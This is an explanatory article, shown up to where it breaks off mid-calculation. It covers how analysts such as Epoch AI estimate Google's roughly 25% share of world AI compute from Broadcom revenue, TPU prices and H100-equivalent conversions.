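# Estimates of Google's share of the world's AI compute

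## What is being estimated and why it is not public

Google's share of the world's AI compute is the fraction of the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips that Google owns. Google does not publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known estimate is from April 2026, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, opened a database of chip ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is the unit of comparison. A stock of 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) is a mix of chips with the same combined rated speed as 5 million H100s.

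Epoch AI's ownership series runs from the first quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2025. The group left early 2026 out of its comparison of the big owners because it had not finalized the numbers. Data on shipments are more current. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. That is about half of all the TPU capacity in the April estimate, so the 5 million figure is a poor guide to what Google owns now. Adding the new chips to Google's total would not give its current share, because Google began selling TPUs to other companies in 2026 and the world's total has also been growing.

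Google was believed to lead in AI compute before its share was estimated. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* described an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which estimated that Google's TPUs amounted to at least 600,000 H100e and concluded that Google probably had more AI compute than any other company. Calculating Google's share also required a world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* provided one, counting more than 15 million H100e across the major chipmakers. The April database then divided an updated total among owners.

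### The chips and how Google gets them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor specialized for the calculations behind AI models, which consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, called matrices. Google owns both graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from Nvidia, and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it designs itself. Programmers can use GPUs for many kinds of work with software such as Nvidia's CUDA. TPUs have fixed circuits for multiplying large matrices, according to Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní*, which makes them very efficient at AI work but limits their other uses. Google trained Gemini 3 and its later models on TPUs and also uses TPUs to run them.

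Google still buys many Nvidia chips. One likely reason is that its cloud customers mostly want Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data also cites an industry analyst who claims that a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy GPUs.

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs but does not manufacture them. Broadcom, a large US chip designer, works out the physical design, manages supply and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes. Outsiders depend heavily on this arrangement because Google keeps what it pays Broadcom private, but Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Broadcom's executives also discuss TPUs with investors. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes chief executive Hock Tan as saying that production shipments of a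 new model, the TPU 8i, have begun.

Google is one of the hyperscalers, the largest data-center operators. The US hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their hardware, so an estimator has to decide who "owns" a rented chip. Epoch AI counts it as the cloud company's, according to its *FAQ*, so a TPU that the AI developer Anthropic rents from Google is Google's. This rule is informal and isn't based on a strict legal or accounting test, and outside investors own part of some of the hardware in the database. "Google" in these figures means all of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the 5 million H100e is much more than is available to Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory.

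### What Alphabet publishes

Alphabet reports its total capital expenditure, which rose from $52 billion in 2024 to just over $90 billion in 2025. The total includes buildings, networks and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and Alphabet does not consistently report AI spending separately. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, about a seventh of the total. Buying a third more or a third fewer TPUs would have changed Alphabet's capital expenditure by less than 5%.

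Alphabet also reports cloud revenue, but the figure is nearly useless as a measure of chips. It combines rented TPUs with rented GPUs, ordinary computing and software, and it excludes whatever Google's search, advertising and research divisions use themselves. Cloud revenue was $24.77 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% on the year before, and included sales of TPUs to other companies for the first time, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports growth of 103% in the third quarter. Google's executives sometimes discuss TPU volumes in relative terms. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told an investors' conference that its TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's but, in ServerNews' account, didn't give the size of either.

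Google discloses much more about its engineering. SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release reveals extent of AI* reports that Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, has 192 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, and that Google can link up to 9,216 of the chips in one "pod", a group that works as a single machine. For the eighth generation, Lupa.cz reports pods of up to 9,600 chips for the TPU 8t, which trains models, and 1,152 chips for the TPU 8i, which runs them. It also describes a network that can join 134,000 TPUs in one data center and a million overall. Estimators need the speed specifications to convert TPUs into H100-equivalents. The pod sizes are easier to misread. They give the maximum number of chips in a pod, but Google does not disclose how many pods it has built.

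Alphabet does not publish how many TPUs it has bought, how many it has installed, or how its AI hardware is divided between TPUs and GPUs.

The figures are probably not public partly because of how Google's business works. Through 2025 Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, so it had no chip sales to report. It installed the chips in its own data centers and recorded them as capital spending. Nvidia, by contrast, sells its chips and readily gives investors large shipment figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China.

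But this cannot be the full explanation, because Amazon is in much the same position as Google and has published a count. It also designs AI chips for its own cloud, and in February 2026 it told investors that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. OpenAI has disclosed its compute in units of electrical power, reporting 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it is the only leading AI developer to have published a series of such figures. Alphabet could release a comparable figure but has not. As a result, estimators cannot check their counts of TPUs, the largest part of Google's compute, against a company statement, as they can for Nvidia's and Amazon's chips.

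### The share as a fraction

Without a published count, estimators assemble the share from parts:

share = (T + G) / W

Google's share of the world's AI compute is the combined capacity of its TPUs and the GPUs it owns, divided by the capacity of all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), which it calculates from each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In the April estimate, Google has about 5 million H100e, with almost 4 million in TPUs and a little over 1 million in GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which gives Google the headline share of 25%.

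Each term comes from different evidence.

| Term | Size at end of 2025 | How estimators get it |
|---|---|---|
| T: Google's TPUs | almost 4 million H100e | Google's part of Broadcom's AI chip revenue, divided by an estimated price per TPU; other analysts start from factory capacity |
| G: Google's GPUs | a little over 1 million H100e | Nvidia's sales, multiplied by analysts' estimates of Google's part of them |
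| W: all AI chips | roughly 20 million H100e | A sum over chipmakers: revenue divided by price for Nvidia and AMD, the TPU count again, Amazon's disclosure, analysts' counts for Huawei |

TPUs count toward both Google's total and the world's, so an error in T partly cancels out when calculating the share. Epoch AI's interval for T runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. With round numbers (T = 4, G = 1, W = 20), Google's share is 25%. If the true T is at the bottom of the interval, Google's total falls by 0.9 million, or 18%, but the world's total also falls by 0.9 million, and the share falls to about 21%. If T is at the top, the share is about 27%.

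The effect of a mistake in G is not reduced in this way. W already contains all of Nvidia's sales, whoever bought the chips, so if an estimator credits Google with 200,000 H100e that belong to Microsoft, W doesn't change and the share is one percentage point too high. W can also be wrong on its own. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the database was corrected on April 15, nine days after the launch, because it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. This had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. With Google's total held at 5 million H100e, the correction raises its share from 24% to 25%.

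The world total also leaves out some AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begins with 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chipmakers. It does not subtract retired chips. The ownership comparison omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Including them would lower Google's share slightly.

The figures mostly count chips that suppliers have delivered, but it can take weeks or months for a delivered chip to start running. Epoch AI estimates that if the delay is one quarter, perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. The delay changes Google's share only if Google's differs from everyone else's, and Google has not published a count of installed chips that would show whether it does.

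### Who makes the estimates, and for whom

Researchers want the figure because computing capacity limits how much AI research, training and deployment anyone can do. Who owns the compute also matters, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs and depend on the owners. Governments are at least as interested in how countries compare. In the April database, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute, a figure directly relevant to US export controls.

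Epoch AI serves this audience with *AI Chip Owners*, which is free to use, has open data and methods, and carries a warning against treating it as financial analysis. The group also sells custom research and advisory services, according to its home page. Another public tally, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), counts Nvidia's data-center GPUs by owner or operator and sorts them into deployed, installing and announced. Its GPU charts are not enough to calculate Google's share, because most of Google's capacity is in TPUs.

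Subscription research firms know more but publish less of what they know. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, keeps Google's quarterly TPU shipments in a subscription product called the Accelerator Model and refers its newsletter readers there for the latest figures. Subscribers pay partly to get information early. By its own account, SemiAnalysis told clients in early August 2025 that orders for Google's TPUs had risen massively for 2026, and in early September that Anthropic would take at least a million of them. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. A firm has good reason to advertise predictions like these and less reason to discuss the ones that failed, so the record SemiAnalysis presents in its own newsletter is weak evidence of its accuracy.

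Other firms publish partial information. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, has forecast that Google's TPU shipments would remain the largest among cloud providers and grow by more than 40% in 2026, but a rank and a growth rate don't give a number of chips. In notes on Broadcom's results, Counterpoint Research has named Google, Meta and ByteDance as the customers it believes are behind the custom-chip revenue. This helps with T, because an estimator has to subtract the other customers' revenue before dividing by a price. Omdia, another market research company, estimated how many Nvidia chips each hyperscaler bought in 2024, and Epoch AI uses that estimate for G.

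Bank analysts write for investors and mostly make forecasts. In August 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of the year and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to ServerNews. The bank was estimating the effect on Google's revenue, so it counted future sales in units of power, whereas estimating Google's share of compute requires a count of the chips Google already has. Asianet Newsable reported one analyst's forecast that TPU output would reach roughly 3 million by 2027 alongside the news that Goldman Sachs had raised its target for Broadcom's share price from $380 to $435. Supply-chain analysts instead estimate how many TPUs the factories could have made, given TSMC's capacity and the supply of memory.

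These groups read one another's work. Epoch AI relies heavily on the analysts' public research and says its own work is no substitute for their paid research. When its estimate is close to a bank's or a research firm's, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

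## Putting different chips into one unit

Google's AI chips differ enormously in speed. A TPU v7 (Ironwood) can do about 17 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as a TPU v4, which Google introduced in 2021, so adding up the number of chips would say little about Google's computing capacity. Estimators first convert each type of chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

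"Peak" speed is the maximum speed listed in the maker's specifications. "8-bit" refers to the number of bits used to store each number in the calculation. Chips can usually multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, and AI developers often accept the lower precision. Epoch AI accepts either of the two common 8-bit formats, FP8 and INT8, and uses 16-bit speed for chips without 8-bit support.

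A "dense" speed assumes that the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications, where one of the numbers is zero. An estimator who used the sparse speed for Nvidia's newer GPUs and the dense speed for the H100 would credit the newer GPUs with twice as much computing power as they should.

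The table applies the formula to the specifications that Google, Nvidia and Amazon publish. It also lists memory, which the formula ignores.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Google TPU v5e | 393 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Google TPU v5p | 918 | 0.46 | 95 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 | 32 |
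| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.3 | 192 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 180–192 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 96 |

The TPU v7's ratio to the H100 is 4,614 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.3, so one million TPU v7s are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. The B200 and B300 have almost the same ratio, although Nvidia's ratings for the versions in its largest rack systems give about 2.5.

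Using 16-bit speeds instead, as Epoch AI did in its 2024 estimate, would barely change most of these ratios, because most of the chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. But the TPU v4 runs at the same speed in both, so its ratio would double to 0.28.

Epoch AI's shipment estimates indirectly suggest that eighth-generation TPUs are worth more than 2.5 H100e each. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100e per chip, but the TPU v7 is worth only 2.3 and every older TPU less. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their combined capacity doubled, so the second-quarter average was about 2.1. These estimates are rounded, so they can't give a precise ratio for the TPU 8t or the TPU 8i.

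### Confusing H100-equivalents with chips

Some press reports say that Google owns 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. These appear to be H100e figures misreported as chip counts. They total 5.1 million and match the TPU and GPU parts of Epoch AI's April estimate.

The number of physical chips could be very different from the number of H100e. Google's 1.3 million H100e of GPU capacity would be 1.3 million GPUs if they were all H100s or H200s, but fewer than 600,000 if they were all B200s. The number of TPUs could be higher or lower than the H100e figure. 3.8 million H100e could be 1.6 million TPU v7s, 4.1 million TPU v6es or 19 million TPU v5es. Google has a mixture of generations, so its real number of TPUs depends on how many of each it bought.

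The mistake matters most when someone converts the figures a second time. If they read 3.8 million H100e as 3.8 million TPU v7s and multiply by 2.3, they get a capacity of 8.7 million H100e for Google's TPUs. If they also add the increase to the world total, Google's share appears to be about 40% instead of 25%.

### What peak speed leaves out

Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ a lot in how much useful work they do. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate because chips also differ in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software stability. It considers the conversions most accurate for training, where calculation speed is typically the bottleneck.

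During training, a chip processes many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) at once. It uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. During inference, which means running a trained model, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory again for each new token. Serving many users at once lets the chips use each read for several users, but the arithmetic circuits can still be idle much of the time because data hasn't arrived. A chip with faster memory may therefore produce more text than one with a higher peak speed.

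The amount of memory matters too. Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, has a version with 397 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which take up about 397 gigabytes in 8-bit form. Storing them takes at least five H100s, three H200s or 13 TPU v6es. By Epoch AI's measure, however, an H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, and a v6e counts as almost one, even though it has well under half the memory of an H100. Google can partly make up for this by linking many TPUs together.

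Epoch AI has separately estimated the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips by multiplying the number of each model shipped each quarter by that model's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 shipments together, so Epoch AI has to model how quickly the H200 replaced the H100 from six public data points. An H100e count avoids this problem because the two chips have the same peak speed.

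Another omission is the links between chips. Large models run on many chips that have to exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave the chips waiting. This is especially important for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model a long history at each one. To avoid processing the whole history again, the system keeps the model's intermediate results for it in a KV cache. Long histories fill the fast memory, so the system has to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks. It also has to send each request to the chips that already hold the right cache or copy the cache between machines. SemiAnalysis therefore describes agentic inference as a problem for the whole system.

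The formula also leaves out 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are at least twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, so a developer who can accept the lower precision gets much more from a B200 than its 8-bit rating of 2.3 suggests.

Finally, no chip runs at its peak speed all the time. The fraction of that speed it reaches depends on the model and the software as well as the hardware. If this fraction were the same for Google and all other owners, Google's share would not change. Suppose instead that Google's chips reached a fraction 20% higher than everyone else's, perhaps because Google designs its chips, software and models together. Its 5 million H100e would then do the work of 6 million, and its share of the work would be about 29% instead of 25%. No public measurement of this fraction covers all of Google's data centers, so it is unclear whether Google's share should be adjusted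 up, down or not at all.

### Measured results for TPUs

Outside tests of TPUs have recently become available, but only for one generation. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports what SemiAnalysis calls the first third-party inference results for the TPU v7. In tests running Qwen3.5 in 8-bit form, the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

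This doesn't mean that a TPU v7 is 50% faster. The two Nvidia chips have almost the same peak 8-bit speed, and a lower cost per chip could give the TPU an advantage per dollar even if all three generated text at the same rate. The test was also relatively favorable to Google, because Qwen3.5 was the first model that Google's engineers had prepared for the new TPU software and the comparison used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

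In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, reported tests on long tasks with many steps, more like the work of AI agents. The results varied by model:

- On GLM-5.2 in 8-bit form, the TPU v7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X, depending on how fast each user received text. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper in 4-bit form, with some loss of quality.
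- On Qwen3.5, the TPU v7 in 8-bit form beat Nvidia's GB300 system in 8-bit form at every speed and roughly equaled it in 4-bit form. The GB300 combines B300 GPUs with Nvidia's own central processors.
- On Kimi K3, whose parameters are stored in 4-bit form, the TPU v7 was competitive with the GB300 and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as several other chips.
- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, the TPU v7 was competitive, although Meta had designed the model with GPUs in mind.

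These results make it hard to argue that outsiders use the TPU v7 so poorly that H100e greatly overstates it. The results are weaker evidence about Google's whole stock, which includes many older TPUs with less memory.

Measured performance can also change while the hardware stays the same. Shan and colleagues report that after the TPU v7's Qwen3.5 result, Nvidia assigned engineers to improve its own. They still found Nvidia's first new 4-bit entry 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range, but further software work could narrow the gap. If estimators used such benchmarks to convert chips into a common unit, Google's estimated share would change with software updates even if nobody bought a chip. Peak speed is a cruder measure, but it is stable and available for every major chip.

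### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which accounts for some of these differences without testing every chip. It adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of peak speeds (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI made the change because inference performance can improve much more than calculating speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

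The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the modeled workload. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens that is already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The new tokens are therefore only about 0.4% of the total. The chip does relatively little new calculation but has to store and read an enormous cache, so a chip with a lot of fast memory scores well. The inputs are:

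- calculating speed
- memory capacity
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of data exchange between chips
- support for low-precision arithmetic, such as 4-bit

The conversion rate between chips depends heavily on the choice of workload. By peak 8-bit speed, a B300 equals between 2.3 and 2.5 H200s. In Epoch AI's model, each GB300 GPU has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200.

Nvidia reports an even larger gap on another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf from Artificial Analysis, with its GB300 system running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The test uses recorded coding tasks that average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the context in Epoch AI's model, and requires the system to answer within set times. The figure is Nvidia's own maximum for one model and one speed requirement, so it is not a general conversion rate, but it shows how much the ratio between the same two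 chips can change with the task and the unit.

Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. iXBT reports that the 90% interval for the inference figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type were shipped.

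Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only 50% of its peak computing capacity:

| Chips | Share of agentic inference capacity | Share of peak 8-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, all | about 73% | 50% |
| of which B300 and GB300 | about 47% | |
| of which B200 and GB200 | about 26% | |
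| All other chips | about 27% | 50% |
| of which Google TPU v7 | about 14% | |

Blackwell chips made up half of the peak capacity but supplied 73% of the inference capacity. On average, one H100e of Blackwell chips could serve about 2.7 times as many agent requests as one H100e of other chips.

The 14% for the TPU v7 leaves out Google's older TPUs and all of its Nvidia GPUs, and it may include some TPUs that Google has sold to other companies. It is therefore not Google's share of inference capacity. In the table, chips other than Blackwell supply 27% of capacity, so all TPU generations together can't supply more than that. Calculating Google's share would mean adding its Blackwell and older GPUs to the TPU total and subtracting any TPUs that other companies own.

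Google's share is probably smaller under the index than in H100e. The index gives more weight to Blackwell chips, and Google had proportionally fewer of them than the other large owners because TPUs made up almost four-fifths of its compute at the end of 2025. The TPU v7 could offset part of this difference. If it supplied less than 14% of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026, its share of the world total is larger under the index than in H100e, as Blackwell's is. The share held by Google's older TPUs, most of which have little memory, is probably smaller under the index.

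The IPI should not replace H100e for every purpose, because it describes only one kind of inference. A company that uses its chips mainly for training could have less inference capacity than a rival and still train larger models. The index also leaves out software maturity and the efficiency of particular models.

Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3 running on the GB300, and the real throughput was about half the modeled value. If every chip fell short by half, the shares would stay the same. But the check covered only one AI model on one Nvidia system. The 14% would be too low if the TPU v7 came closer to its modeled value than the GB300 did, and too high if it fell further short.

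Inference capacity may also grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The gain in capacity from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, the next Nvidia generation, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU.

### Counting power or money instead

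Besides the number of chips and their H100e, Epoch AI's sales data also includes the chips' power and cost. Comparing owners by either power or cost would probably make Google's share smaller.

Power is a convenient unit because companies and data-center developers often announce capacity in megawatts or gigawatts. Epoch AI uses each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most power it can draw continuously. A whole data center draws about twice as much as its chips alone, because it also runs other equipment and cools the chips. Comparing one company's chip power with another's data-center power would therefore be off by about a factor of two.

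Google's share by power is lower than its share by H100e if its chips need less electricity than average for the same speed. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts when their total capacity was 15 million H100e, or about 670 watts per H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. When Google announced the TPU v7, it said a full pod of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 megawatts, or less than 1,100 watts per chip. Each chip is worth 2.3 H100e, so a TPU v7 needs about 470 watts per H100e, roughly 30% less than the world average.

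If all of Google's TPUs were this efficient, its share by power would be about 19% instead of 25%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because older chips generally use more electricity for the same speed. Counting by power gives Google a smaller share because its chips are efficient, so this method is better suited to comparing electricity demand than computing capacity.

Measuring chips by the money spent on them would probably reduce Google's share even more. Most of Google's capacity is in TPUs, whereas most other owners pay Nvidia's prices, which include a large profit margin. Epoch AI noted a similar effect when it calculated the average performance per dollar of AI chips, because weighting each chip by spending gave Nvidia's higher-priced hardware a large influence on the result.

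Suppose, for illustration, that Google pays half as much per H100e for TPUs as owners pay for other chips. Its 4 million H100e in TPUs would then count as 2 million, and its total as 3 million. The world total would fall from 20 million to 18 million, and Google's share would be about 17%, even though the computing capacity in its data centers would be the same.

Measuring compute by spending also gives too much weight to old chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improved by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent at the end of the period bought about three times as much computing speed as one spent at the beginning. A company that bought early would therefore appear to own more compute than one that bought the same capacity later.

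## Counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

TPUs make up almost four-fifths of Google's estimated computing capacity, so the estimate of its share depends mainly on how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI works this out from what Google pays for them, starting from Broadcom's AI revenue:

spending on TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × XPU share × Google's part of the XPU revenue

number of TPUs = spending on TPUs ÷ average price of a TPU

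Epoch AI then converts the count for each generation into H100e.

Broadcom calls the custom AI chips it supplies "XPUs", and Google's TPUs are the largest part of them. Broadcom publishes its AI revenue, and its executives sometimes tell investors what share of it comes from XPUs. The other inputs to the TPU count are estimates.

Epoch AI sets a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. A program picks a value from each range, calculates the number of TPUs, and repeats this thousands of times with new values. This method is called a Monte Carlo model. The median of the results is the estimate, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90% interval.

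### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI revenue comes from XPUs and from networking chips, which connect AI chips to one another. Its executives have said that XPUs bring in roughly 65–70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 the total was $12.2 billion, so XPUs brought in about $8–8.5 billion.

Broadcom had two main XPU customers that year, Google and Meta. Meta reported that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom, and subtracting this leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. If Meta spent some of that money on networking chips, the estimate for Google is too low, by at most $987 million.

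In fiscal 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. On the call about the third quarter, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Broadcom put XPUs at 65% of AI revenue. If that was also true of the whole year, XPUs brought in about $13 billion. Google's part is harder to find than in 2024, because no simple subtraction is available. Epoch AI estimates it in three ways:

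- Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by about 75% from 2024 to 2025. If Google's spending with Broadcom rose at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion.
- Some estimates put Google at about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, which would be about $12 billion. The bank HSBC forecast a share of 78% for 2026, and the 2025 share was probably higher because Broadcom's newer customers had hardly started buying.
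- Other analysts' models have Google paying Broadcom $11–13 billion.

The top of the first range is too high, because Google could have paid the full $13 billion only if Broadcom's other two XPU customers in 2025 had paid nothing. The second and third estimates are not fully independent, since analysts also start from Broadcom's published revenue. Still, $12 billion is a reasonable central figure and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a billion or two.

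| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue | $12.2 billion | about $20 billion |
| of which XPUs | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| of which Google's TPUs | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |

Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on November 2, 2025. To get figures for calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. When shipments are growing, this dates some chips slightly too early.

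### What Google pays for a chip

Few reports of TPU prices exist, so Epoch AI first estimates what each generation costs to make. It adds up four parts:

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC makes many dies on one wafer, so the cost of a die is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working dies on it. Larger dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and more of them have defects.
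- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory mounted beside the die. Its cost is the price per gigabyte times the number of gigabytes.
- Packaging joins the die and the memory. TSMC's process for this is called CoWoS, and Epoch AI infers its price from what TSMC has disclosed about its packaging revenue and from reports about who gets the capacity.
- The remaining parts include the circuit board, the power supply components, and the assembly and testing of the finished module.

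Broadcom then adds its profit. Gross margin is the fraction of the selling price that remains after the cost of making the product, so:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500.

Epoch AI uses margins of 50–65%. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips (XPUs) could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then around 75%. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly told investors that XPU margins were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that XPU margins had fallen to 45–50% and said they would be close to those of Broadcom's other chips, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 60–65%. Tan has an interest in persuading investors that margins are high, so it makes sense to keep the lower half of the range.

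The margin has a large effect on the number of chips. If it is 50% instead of 60%, the $2,500 chip costs Google $2,000, and the same spending buys 25% more chips. If it is 65%, the chip costs about $2,860 and the spending buys 12.5% fewer.

The first three columns of figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The last divides the H100e rating of each chip by its median price.

| TPU | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per $1 million |
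|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 41 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 74 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 77 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 226 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 194 |

The v5p costs more than the v6e even though it is only half as fast. Memory probably accounts for most of the difference, since the v5p has 95 gigabytes of HBM and the v6e has 32. Epoch AI says elsewhere in its methodology that HBM generally costs $10–20 per gigabyte, or $950–1,900 for the v5p and $320–640 for the v6e. Google paid for this memory because large training runs need it, but the H100e rating doesn't count it, so the v5p looks like a poor purchase by that measure.

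Outside reports mostly support Epoch AI's price estimates. A semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians. It put the v7 at $8,000, a third less than Epoch AI's $12,000, but one analyst estimated $13,000 and The Information, a technology news outlet, reported $12,000. Published TPU prices often come from analysts' own cost models, so a match does not necessarily confirm what Google paid. Component prices also depend on the contract, and Google's large orders should get it good terms.

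### Which chips Broadcom was making

The average price depends on the production mix, the proportions in which Broadcom supplied the different TPU generations. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes these proportions, and the press rarely covers them. This is the least checkable part of the method, because Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with unnamed TPU experts and analysts.

The experts' main point is that TPU production tends to move quickly from one chip to the next, with little overlap. Nvidia usually keeps making an old generation for several quarters after introducing a new one. But two TPU product lines run side by side. One has smaller, cheaper chips (v4, v5e and v6e), and the other has bigger chips with more memory, suited to training (v5p and v7). Each new chip replaces the previous one in its own line.

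Google's announcements help date the production of each TPU generation. Production has usually started by the time Google previews a new TPU for cloud customers. For example, Google previewed the v5e in August 2023, after Broadcom had been making it in meaningful numbers for several months. Epoch AI therefore assumes that production of each generation starts before or around its preview and reaches full volume by the time the chip is generally available.

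On this basis, the v5e replaced the v4 during 2023, and the v5p joined it at the end of that year. The v6e replaced the v5e around the end of 2024, and the v7 followed in the second half of 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the v6e count rose from about 40,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 405,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and 659,000 in the second.

### A worked example for 2025

Suppose Google spent $12 billion and bought the following mix of chips, chosen only for illustration: 45% v6e, 40% v5p and 15% v7. The average price is

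0.45 × $4,100 + 0.40 × $6,000 + 0.15 × $12,000 = $6,045

and $12 billion buys about 2 million chips. Their average speed is

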